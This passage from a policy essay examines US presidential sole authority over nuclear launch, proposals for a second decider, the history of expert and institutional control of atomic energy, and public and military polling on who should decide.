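4. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It can send the message roughly a minute after the president gives the order.
5. The crews check the message against codes in their safes, unlock the weapons and launch. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles about 15 minutes after. Nobody can call them back.

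The defence secretary does not have to confirm a president's nuclear launch order, as the former missile officer Bruce Blair explained in Arms Control Today (2018), although many people believe otherwise.

The crews could not easily stop an order either. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least two would comply would be 1 − 6/32, or about 81%. This design keeps the missiles usable if an attack destroys some of the control centres, but it also makes a refusal by a few officers almost useless. The crews, who work underground, would also know too little to judge the order.

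Any real check therefore has to come from the senior officers who speak to the president. The law requires them to refuse an illegal order, and under the laws of war a strike must be necessary, aim at military targets and not do excessive harm to civilians. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle he couldn't imagine officers simply carrying out an illegal launch. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

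War weakens this protection, because a president can more easily find a legal justification. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million American ones. It could be lawful if the president's lawyers believed it would have that result. Weaver was not very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day, but he thought there was little protection against one who behaved erratically in a war.

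Officials have twice tried to informally add a second decider. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour and told officers to check any nuclear order with him or the secretary of state. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers in the launch system to call him if Trump gave such an order. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch, so both relied on officers to disobey the president or at least delay.

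Presidents have often been more cautious than this system requires them to be. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined every president from Truman to Biden. Most were horrified by the plans for all-out nuclear war and asked for smaller options, which the military was sometimes slow to provide. Many made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out. They consulted advisers but did not always follow the advice. The best evidence in favour of a single leader is that fourteen people with very different temperaments held this power and none used a nuclear weapon after August 1945.

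### Proposals for a second decider

Two proposals would limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, but not the power to retaliate. The current bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) in Markey's version, would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so the bill would come close to banning first strikes.

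The bill defines first use as a nuclear attack made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. It is unclear whether missiles still in the air count as a strike. If they don't, a president could not legally retaliate until the first one landed, which goes further than many supporters of the bill may realise. The president's freedom to retaliate would also depend on what two appointed officials confirm.

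In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed a smaller change, which they developed in a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article. The defence secretary would certify that an order was valid and came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither certification would be required during an enemy attack. These checks could help against a forged order or a technical fault as well as a reckless president.

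The main objection to both ideas is that they would weaken deterrence. Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) that nuclear weapons must always work when the president needs them and never work otherwise. If 535 members of Congress might delay or refuse a launch, an enemy may doubt that the weapons will always work and so take more risks. She thinks even two officials could cause a harmful delay. A CSIS briefing paper records a similar worry that extra complexity would make American promises to allies less credible.

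This objection is weaker for a nuclear attack on the United States, since both proposals leave retaliation to the president. It is stronger when a large conventional army threatens to invade an ally. The United States has long let enemies believe it might use nuclear weapons first in such a war, and requiring a vote in Congress would make that threat less believable. How much this matters depends on how many invasions the threat prevents, which nobody can measure.

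Critics of the proposals also point to the system's record. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (Duke University, 2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, begins its argument with the more than seventy years in which the system helped deter nuclear use. That record is encouraging, but it is too short to rule out a serious risk. If the chance of American nuclear use had been 3.8% in every year since NSC-30, the chance of 78 years without any would be 0.962⁷⁸, or about 5%. The chance of at least one use in the next twenty years would be about 54%, though the true risk may be far lower.

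The defence secretary has a different weakness as a certifying official, because the president appoints him and can dismiss him. A president determined to strike could replace a secretary who refused, though finding a willing successor would take time. Knight-Boyle also makes the opposite objection, that an unelected official should not have a veto over an elected president. Both objections have some force, and they favour Congress as the second decider, although it is also the slowest option.

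Other countries' practices suggest that deterrence is still possible when a second person is involved in the decision. War on the Rocks reports that almost all nuclear-armed states claim some version of a two-person rule, though the details are often unclear and the second person may have little real power to refuse. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher found little support in the US Congress for the reform bills and thought they were unlikely to advance. Whitlark would rather have presidents train for nuclear decisions and consult Congress in peacetime. Those steps would improve the advice a president gets, but they would not stop a president who ignored it.

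### What the scientists advised

Scientists had a formal role before the first bomb fell. In May 1945 the war secretary, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its scientific panel consisted of four physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel reported on whether the United States could demonstrate the bomb instead of dropping it on a city. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

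In the same report, the four experts wrote that they had thought about atomic energy longer than most people but had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised. Robert Dahl later made the same point in arguing against rule by experts. Yet the experts' recommendation depended on whether a demonstration would have made Japan surrender. That was a question about Japanese politics, and none of the four was an expert on Japan.

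Many of their colleagues disagreed. On 12 July, four days before the first test explosion, the director of the atomic laboratory in Chicago, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. Compton and Daniels published the results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1948. Respondents had to choose one of five ways to use the new weapon:

| Option, in shortened form | Votes | Share |
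|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most effective for a quick Japanese surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
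| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 15% chose the option closest to the panel's advice, while 83% wanted some kind of demonstration. But the most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over empty land, an attack on a naval base or even the destruction of one city followed by a pause. So although most of the scientists rejected unrestricted immediate use, we can't tell from the poll how many would have rejected the bombing of Hiroshima.

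It also shows how much expert advice depends on which experts a government asks. The four panel members and the 150 laboratory staff came from the same project, but they disagreed about tactics, Japanese politics and how many lives to risk for a chance of avoiding the attack. Physics couldn't settle those questions. The poll did not change the plans.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The clearest conflict between experts and a president came four years later. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October under Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build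 the hydrogen bomb.

The panel's members disagreed about how far to go in opposing the weapon. Six thought the United States should never build it, partly because its destructive power had no natural limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light, but wanted the government to invite other countries to renounce it too. The panel also had technical objections, since nobody yet had a design that worked and the effort could divert scarce reactor material from ordinary atomic bombs. Even so, it estimated that a determined programme had a better than even chance of success within five years.

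The commissioners were also divided, with three of the five against going ahead. Truman asked a committee made up of the secretary of state, the secretary of defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to review the question. Lilienthal had doubts, but all three signed a recommendation to proceed with the research. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

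The panel's technical forecast was fairly accurate. The design that scientists were considering in 1949 did not work, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. It is harder to say whether Truman was right. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did. Sakharov's opinion carries weight, but he had no part in Stalin's decisions. If Sakharov was right, the restraint the panel advised would have left the United States behind, but if an agreement had been possible, Truman missed a chance to prevent the most dangerous part of the arms race.

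The panel could only advise, so Truman did nothing improper by overruling it. The later treatment of its chairman, Oppenheimer, is more troubling. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance after hearings that examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb alongside his past communist associations. The US energy secretary cancelled that decision in 2022, long after his death. Advisers who can lose their careers over unwelcome advice have a reason to withhold it, and if they do, the leader loses much of the benefit of asking them.

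### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

For much of the first year after World War II, Americans argued over what sort of institution should control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945, drafted by War Department lawyers, would have created a part-time commission of nine members. Military officers could have served on it, and the president would have had little control over it. Many atomic scientists campaigned against the bill because they feared military control and the bill's harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. Truman supported the bill at first but later changed his mind.

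Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill proposed five full-time civilian commissioners. Congress passed it in 1946 after adding a committee through which the military could make its views known. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. It owned the country's nuclear material, ran the factories and laboratories, and kept the bombs. This put a standing institution between the armed forces and the weapons, but the president could order it to hand them over. The president ordered large transfers in the 1950s, and military custody became normal.

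The commission struggled most with a task Congress gave it in 1954, when it allowed private companies to own reactors and asked the commission both to encourage the industry and to keep it safe. Strict safety rules could slow the growth the commissioners were supposed to promote. By the early 1970s critics accused the agency of playing down risks, and at public hearings on emergency cooling some of its own researchers questioned whether its rules were adequate. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, assigning development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

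This problem differs from the capture George Stigler described, because Congress had built the conflict into the commissioners' job and no company had to win them over. Separating the tasks removed that conflict but not the risk of capture.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny found the new agency poorly organised and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Jimmy Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more power in an emergency.

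Later critics mostly accused the agency of wrongly refusing applications, or of delaying them so long that the effect was the same. In his executive order of 23 May 2025 on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Trump complained that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on keeping existing ones running within a year. He also ordered it to rewrite its regulations and asked it to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk.

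The complaint about delay is reasonable, but the number of reactors is weak evidence for it. American companies stopped ordering new reactors partly because costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected. The agency also licensed several reactors after 2012 that companies chose not to build. A deadline will reduce wrongful refusals only if slow reviews were causing them. If the agency needed that time to find faults, the deadline will increase wrongful approvals.

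### The president's power to remove commissioners

Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the agency. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause.

The Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal a year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. She had the same legal protection as Hanson. On 29 June 2026 the court held, six to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of commissions like hers.

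The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and be removable by him. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument about accountability resembled Hamilton's. He wrote, as quoted by Texas Standard, that only removal keeps officials accountable to the president "and the President to the people." According to *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* (Lucas and O'Neil, 2026), he also noted that some delegates in 1787 had wanted an executive council instead of one president, and had lost. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the constitution has no clause about removal and that independent agencies go back to 1887.

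According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court treated issuing binding rules and judging cases against private parties as executive power, and the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The court did not rule on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the commission writes safety rules and penalises reactor owners, so the same principle very likely applies to it. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. Sotomayor asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should keep its independence.

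Staggered terms do little to separate an institution from a single leader if a new president can dismiss the commissioners he inherited. Commissioners who can lose their jobs for one unwelcome vote may also judge less independently, which reduces the benefit of having five of them. Supporters of the decision can fairly answer that voters now know whom to blame.

Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies expecting them to have some independence. Congress can still protect part of that independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote requirement would mean that at least one member of the minority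 party had to agree. This protection would fail if the president could leave the minority seats empty and the rule counted only the members in office.

### What the international agency can compel

Early plans for international control went much further than anything that exists now. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once that authority was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and by May 1948 the United Nations commission on the subject had concluded that further talks were useless. NSC-30 gave this failure as a reason not to limit American use of the bomb.

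The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. Inspectors count material, install cameras and take samples at sites that a government has declared. They can ask for access elsewhere, and they have wider rights in countries that accept a voluntary additional protocol.

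The International Atomic Energy Agency has no police or troops, so it cannot force its way into a building. If its 35-member board finds that a country has broken its commitments, the board can cut off assistance and report the country to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto either.

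North Korea shows how far a government can go in resisting this system. In 1993 it refused inspectors access to two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, and the board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its nuclear material, which gave other governments years of warning, but it could not make North Korea stop.

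The International Atomic Energy Agency failed in a different way in Iraq, where its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the programme was at a site they visited regularly, but they were looking mainly at the material Iraq had declared. The agency drew up the additional protocol in response. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in nine days later, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

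The agency has even less authority over reactor safety. It publishes standards and sends expert teams when a government invites them, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises let the agency inspect only civilian sites they have offered. The agency has no role in any country's decision to use a nuclear weapon.

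## Surveys on who should control nuclear weapons

### The public of 1945–50

In the autumn of 1945, one poll found that most Americans opposed international control of the atomic bomb, while another found a slight preference for it. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reports both results. Gallup asked whether the "secret of making atomic bombs" should be put under the control of the new UN Security Council or whether the United States should keep it to itself. In the results released on 27 October, 71% wanted to keep the secret, 17% wanted UN control and 12% had no opinion. Four weeks later, NORC released results from a question about defence, which asked whether the country should rely more on making better bombs than anyone else or on a world organisation that would stop every country, "including our own," from using them. The world organisation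 was chosen by 48%, while 43% chose American bombs and 9% were undecided.

Pollsters at the time usually filled quotas instead of drawing random samples, so a margin of error doesn't strictly apply, but the 31-point gap between the two results is hard to attribute to chance. Gallup asked about giving up something valuable for nothing definite in return, while NORC asked about accepting a limit that would bind everybody. The press then blurred this difference. TIME's *In a Locked Room* reported that 71% opposed giving the United Nations "control of the bomb", although Gallup had asked about the secret. In the same poll, 65% expected other nations to develop bombs anyway.

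In a third question, NORC asked people to suppose that the world organisation did try to prevent atomic war, and to pick the method more likely to work. Of the two options, 54% chose a world government that could ban the bomb everywhere and enforce the ban with a "world-wide FBI", and 31% chose a world police force with its own bombs, which would leave countries free to build theirs. Because people had been told to assume that some international body would act, the result doesn't show majority support for world government. In Canada, a December 1945 question described sharing the secret with a world government that Russia would also join, and 58% wanted to keep the secret while 32% wanted to share it.

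Long interviews in the summer of 1946 help to explain these answers. Eberhart (1947) reported on them for a committee of American social scientists. About 98% of people had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in general terms such as "to work for peace". Those who could overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreign countries. Most of these opponents had just said that other countries could build a bomb fairly soon, but many did not see that this was relevant to the question. *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948) presents the research at book length.

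Half of those interviewed said they were not worried about the bomb at all, though few of them thought it was harmless. They were busy, saw no use in worrying about something they could not change, or left the matter to others. One person said, "I let the government worry about it." Robert Dahl's distinction between delegating authority and losing it fits these interviews well. People who don't know what an institution is for can't set the terms on which it should act, even if they answer when an interviewer asks whether it should control the bomb.

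Support for international control was higher on other questions. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), an MIT doctoral thesis, brought together 131 questions from 39 surveys. In the winter of 1945–46, between 70% and 79% of Americans supported the basic idea. Early in 1946 a majority supported it even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had, though opinion later turned against such a one-sided step. In July 1946, 77% thought an international organisation should be able to punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons. From 1947 to 1949 a small majority still accepted an international agency controlling all American atomic factories, and the news of the first Soviet test did not change that. But each time Gallup asked about the secret up to October 1946, between 64% and 75% wanted to keep it, by Graham's figures, which differ somewhat from those Gallup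 released at the time.

So the public disliked sharing the bomb much more than it disliked mutual restraint. This was close to the official position, since under the American plan of 1946 the United States would also have kept its bombs until a world authority was in place. Graham argues that public opinion, together with British pressure, pushed a reluctant administration into negotiating at all. He also found that officials who opposed international control followed the polls more closely than its supporters did, and framed the debate to suit the results.

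According to Graham, when officials learned in September 1949 of the Soviet atomic test, they wrongly expected Americans to react with hysteria. He calls this belief a major reason for the decisions to enlarge the stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. Polls can show that the public stayed calm, but not how much the fear of panic influenced Harry Truman and his advisers, who also had strategic reasons to go ahead.

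A public with more say might not have been more cautious. In November 1945 Fortune magazine published a poll about how the United States should have used the bomb against Japan. About 54% approved of bombing the two cities "just as we did". Another 23% thought the country should have quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. Only 14% would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and under 5% would not have used the bomb at all. Of the 150 Chicago scientists polled in July, 83% had wanted some kind of demonstration. The scientists answered before anyone knew that Japan would surrender after the bombings, so the two polls are not a fair test of who had better judgement. But the Fortune poll gives some basis for George Allen's worry in 1948 that the public might push a reluctant president to use the bomb.

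### Who should have influence, and who should decide alone

None of the questions Jackson lists under the atomic bomb is about who inside the United States should control it, although Congress was then debating whether to put soldiers or civilians in charge. Recent polls do cover control within the country, and most of them are about the president.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, commissioned a survey of 1,133 US adults, conducted from 8 to 28 February 2023, when Joe Biden was president. *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, by Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner, reports that 61% were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and 38% were comfortable with it. The survey also asked how much influence various groups should have on nuclear weapons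 policy. The shares who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" were 77% for military leaders, 71% for the president, 69% for Congress, 62% for the American people, 48% for academics, 24% for activist groups and 21% for the news media.

Since 71% and 61% add up to 132%, at least 32% of Americans must have both wanted the president to have a good deal of influence and felt uncomfortable with him deciding alone. Among Republicans, the figure is at least 43%. These people wanted the president to take part in the decision but not make it alone, which is roughly what a standing institution provides.

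Truman took the decision to use nuclear weapons away from the generals in 1945, but in 2023 Americans wanted generals to have at least as much influence on nuclear policy as presidents. This suggests that the public does not simply want civilians in charge. But "influence on policy" includes choices such as which missiles to buy, and a respondent could want officers to advise on those without wanting them to be able to order or block a strike. The answers about academics show that people do separate advising from deciding. More Americans trusted academics for information about nuclear weapons (58%) than trusted any other source on the list, including the president (43%) and Congress (37%), but fewer than half wanted academics to have much influence, a division of roles close to what Dahl recommended.

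Being uncomfortable with a rule is also different from wanting to replace it. YouGov, an online polling firm, put a concrete alternative to 1,148 adult US citizens between 30 October and 2 November 2025. YouGov asked which of three statements came closest to their view:

- Congressional approval should always be required for the president to use nuclear weapons (42%).
- Congress should have to approve, except when the president is "retaliating against another country's use of nuclear weapons" (34%).
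- The president should always have the power to use nuclear weapons without needing congressional approval (11%).

The remaining 13% did not choose any of them. The first two groups, which together make up 76%, reject sole presidential authority over first use. On retaliation, the second and third groups, together 45%, agree that the president may act alone, while 42% would still require a vote. The margin of error is about 4 points on each share and over 7 on the gap, so the two sides are statistically tied. The bill from Ed Markey and Ted Lieu follows the middle statement fairly closely, so a sponsor could claim that three quarters of Americans want at least that much, but could not claim majority support for also requiring a vote before retaliation.

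Some of the support for a vote in Congress probably comes from people who don't want nuclear weapons used at all. In the same survey, 56% thought the United States should use them only in response to a nuclear attack, 21% thought it should never use them, and 7% accepted first use in some circumstances. Someone who opposes every first strike has reason to want a vote in Congress, because Congress would probably refuse, or at least take a long time. They need not think legislators would judge the matter better than a president.

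On 30 October, the day that survey began, YouGov's *Do you think the president should or should not have unchecked power* (2025) asked 3,235 US adults a blunter question about nuclear weapons. If the results follow the order of the question, 24% said the president should have unchecked power over them, 56% said he should not, and 20% were not sure. Support was more than twice the 11% who chose the third statement in the other survey, even though the loaded word "unchecked" might be expected to reduce it. This is probably because the blunter question had no middle answer, so people who wanted a president free to retaliate, but not to strike first, had to choose a side.

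### What members of the armed forces said

In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and YouGov surveyed 750 American veterans and serving military personnel. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that 32% thought the president should keep unilateral authority to launch a nuclear weapon, 47% wanted a policy that allowed nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21% wanted no use under any circumstances.

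The first of these options is about who decides, and the other two are about when anyone may use the weapons. A colonel who thinks the president alone should decide, but only in an extreme emergency, could pick either of the first two. Adding up the last two groups therefore doesn't show that 68% of military-trained Americans reject sole authority. In a more useful follow-up question, 44% of those who supported limits wanted authorisation from another authority besides the president, while 62% wanted use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. If the follow-up went only to the 47%, about 21% of the whole sample asked for a second decider.

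UMass Amherst divided the survey's answers into three periods and found that support for unilateral authority fell by 10 points while the survey was running, from 9 to 23 June, as first Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If each period had about 250 respondents, the margin of error on a change between two of them would be nearly 10 points, given the survey's overall margin of 4.3. The fall may be real, but it is about the smallest change the sample could detect. Each period also had different respondents, and people who answer an online survey on the first day may differ from those who answer in the second week.

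An earlier UMass Amherst survey suggests that some people already wanted a second decider before Donald Trump returned to office. It polled 1,500 people from the general public and the military between 19 July and 5 August 2024, when Biden was president. In that survey, 56% of the public and 55% of the military group wanted far stricter conditions for a launch than US policy sets. About a third of those people, or roughly 18% of all respondents, wanted an additional authority, which is not much below the estimate for 2025.

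The 2025 survey also asked respondents what they would do if ordered to help bomb a civilian city with a nuclear weapon. 44% said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse. Real missile crews would know far less about the target than the respondents did, so their refusal rate could be much lower.

### The rule or the president

In 2023, with a Democrat in the White House, 73% of Republicans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, compared with 48% of Democrats. If each party group had a margin of error of about 6 points, as is typical for NORC surveys of this size, the margin on the gap would be 8 or 9 points, so the 25-point difference is too large to be sampling error. El Baz, in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*, also reports that 65% of independents were uncomfortable, and suggests that Democrats would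 be the more uncomfortable party under a Republican president.

Each party's views on sole authority appear to have changed with the president, though the surveys asked different questions. In YouGov's survey of late 2025, with Trump in office, 63% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans chose the statement that would always require congressional approval. If opinion about sole authority were only opinion about the president, we would learn little more from a poll on the subject than from an approval rating.

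Dislike of the president can't explain much of the opposition to sole authority among his own supporters. Under Biden, nearly half of Democrats were uncomfortable with it. Under Trump, only 8% of Republicans told YouGov they were not very or not at all confident in his ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons, while 25% wanted Congress to approve every use. So at least 17% of Republicans did not distrust Trump's judgement but still wanted him to need approval. Among Democrats, 88% lacked confidence in Trump but 63% wanted Congress to approve every use, so at least a quarter distrusted him yet did not want to require a vote every time.

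Questions that name the president measure opinion of him rather than views on who should control nuclear weapons. AP-NORC (2026) asked 1,133 US adults on 19–23 February 2026 how much they trusted Trump "to make the right decisions" about four subjects. On the use of nuclear weapons, 13% trusted him a great deal, 14% quite a bit, 13% a moderate amount, 13% only a little and 47% not at all. In total, 59% had little or no trust in him, compared with 56% on military force abroad, 56% on relations with allies and 55% on relations with adversaries. People who were thinking hard about nuclear launch would surely not give almost the same answer about relations with other countries. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) reports that 92% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 20% of Republicans had little or no trust in him on nuclear weapons, a partisan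 split that looks much like those on other questions about Trump.

Americans' confidence in Trump's judgement about nuclear weapons has changed since 2016, mainly among Republicans. In September 2016, when he was a candidate, 60% of Americans lacked confidence in it, including 89% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans. By late 2025, YouGov found that 53% lacked confidence, including 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans. His first term may have reassured Republicans, or those with doubts may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Neither explanation concerns whether one person should control nuclear weapons.

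### Congress and the 2026 war with Iran

Polls on war powers are only roughly comparable, because they cover ordinary military force, which Congress can still stop after it begins and which doesn't risk destroying the country within hours. They are still useful because pollsters have asked about war powers under both presidents, which makes the effect of party easier to see.

The Institute for Global Affairs, an American think tank, has repeatedly asked whether the president should be able to order military action abroad without approval from Congress. Its report *The New View on American Defense* found that 61% of Americans said he should not around the end of April 2026, in the ninth week of the war with Iran. Among Republicans with an opinion, the share who thought the president needed approval fell from 79% in Biden's last year in office to 50% in October 2025 and 32% during the war.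 More than half of the fall came before the war. A shift this large is hard to explain except by the change of president, followed by a war that the new president started without asking Congress.

The institute changed the question's wording between waves, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The comparison also depends on whether people could answer that they were unsure. The institute reports that support for congressional approval among independents fell 20 points from October, to 59%, but 24% were now unsure and 17% supported the president acting alone. Excluding the unsure, 78% wanted congressional approval (59 out of 76), almost the same as October's 79%. If the October figure also excluded people without a view, independents hardly changed their minds. The Republican figures exclude the undecided, so this problem does not explain the Republican fall.

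*Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* (Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz, 2026) reports a second poll, which Ipsos ran among 1,018 US adults from 27 February to 1 March. The first strikes came on 28 February. Asked about using military force to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, 56% said approval from Congress was necessary, 26% said it was preferable but not necessary, and 14% said it was neither. Approval was considered necessary by 79% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 34% of Republicans. Another 47% of Republicans called it preferable. Answers given before and after the bombing started did not differ significantly.

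That stability is weak evidence against the idea that people rally to a single leader in a crisis, although two days of war is a short test. The Republicans in the middle mostly took the softer option when they had one. If the only choices had been yes or no, they would have had to choose between seeming to oppose the president and seeming to dismiss Congress. Smeltz and colleagues also found that 38% of Americans thought UN Security Council approval was necessary before such an attack. So even on a decision to bomb another country's nuclear sites, many Americans want an international body to have a veto, though fewer than want Congress to have one.

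### When there are only minutes to decide

The questions differ so much that their results can't form a single trend.

| Question, in shortened form | Date | US sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the US keep the secret of the bomb, or put it under the UN Security Council? | Released 27 October 1945 | Adults | Keep 71%, UN 17%, no opinion 12% |
| Rely more on better American bombs, or on a world organisation that stops anyone using them? | Released 24 November 1945 | Adults | Bombs 43%, world organisation 48%, undecided 9% |
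| How comfortable are you with the president's sole authority? | 8–28 February 2023 | 1,133 adults | Uncomfortable 61%, comfortable 38% |
| Should the president keep unilateral authority, or should policy limit or rule out nuclear use? | 9–23 June 2025 | 750 veterans and serving personnel | Keep 32%, limit 47%, rule out 21% |
| Should the president have unchecked power over nuclear weapons? | 30 October 2025 | 3,235 adults | Apparently yes 24%, no 56%, not sure 20% |
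| Should the president need approval from Congress to use nuclear weapons? | 30 October – 2 November 2025 | 1,148 adult citizens | Always 42%, except in retaliation 34%, never 11% |
| How much do you trust Trump on the use of nuclear weapons? | 19–23 February 2026 | 1,133 adults | A great deal or quite a bit 27%, moderately 13%, little or not at all 59% |
| *Near comparison:* is approval from Congress necessary for force against Iran's nuclear sites? | 27 February – 1 March 2026 | 1,018 adults | Necessary 56%, preferable 26%, neither 14% |
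| *Near comparison:* should the president be able to order military action abroad without Congress? | About the end of April 2026 | Adults | No 61% |

None of these questions includes a deadline, which is a serious gap because the main argument for sole authority is speed. YouGov's exception for retaliation comes closest, but "retaliating against another country's use of nuclear weapons" could mean responding while missiles are still in the air, when consulting Congress is impossible, or the day after a city is destroyed, when it is only difficult.

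We also don't know why the 42% would always require approval. Some may accept that a vote would rule out a quick response, and think submarines could still retaliate afterward. Others may never have thought about missile flight times. In the 2023 survey, only 30% of Americans called themselves even somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy, and Smeltz and colleagues did not test whether those people were right. A 2019 University of Maryland survey partly avoided this problem by giving people background and opposing arguments before asking them about first use.

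These polls also give respondents who reject sole authority few alternatives, usually only Congress. Congress appears in several questions and an unnamed "additional oversight authority" in one. No question includes the defence secretary and the attorney general, whom Betts and Waxman would involve, although they could respond much faster than Congress. None offers a panel of experts with veto power either.

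## General attitudes to strong leaders, experts and institutions

Polls about nuclear weapons hardly ever offer experts as an alternative to the president, but surveys about government in general often include questions about whether elected representatives, experts or a strong leader should run the country. These questions don't mention any technology. Researchers have asked them in dozens of countries, so the answers also help show whether American opinion is unusual.

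### Five ways to run a country

Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) reports a survey of 30,861 people in 24 countries between February and May 2023. Respondents rated five systems as a very good, somewhat good, somewhat bad or very bad way to govern their own country. In the median country, these shares called each system good:

- Representatives elected by citizens decide what becomes law (77%).
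- Citizens vote directly on major national issues (70%).
- Experts, not elected officials, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country (58%).
- A strong leader makes decisions without interference from parliament or the courts (26%).
- The military rules the country (15%).

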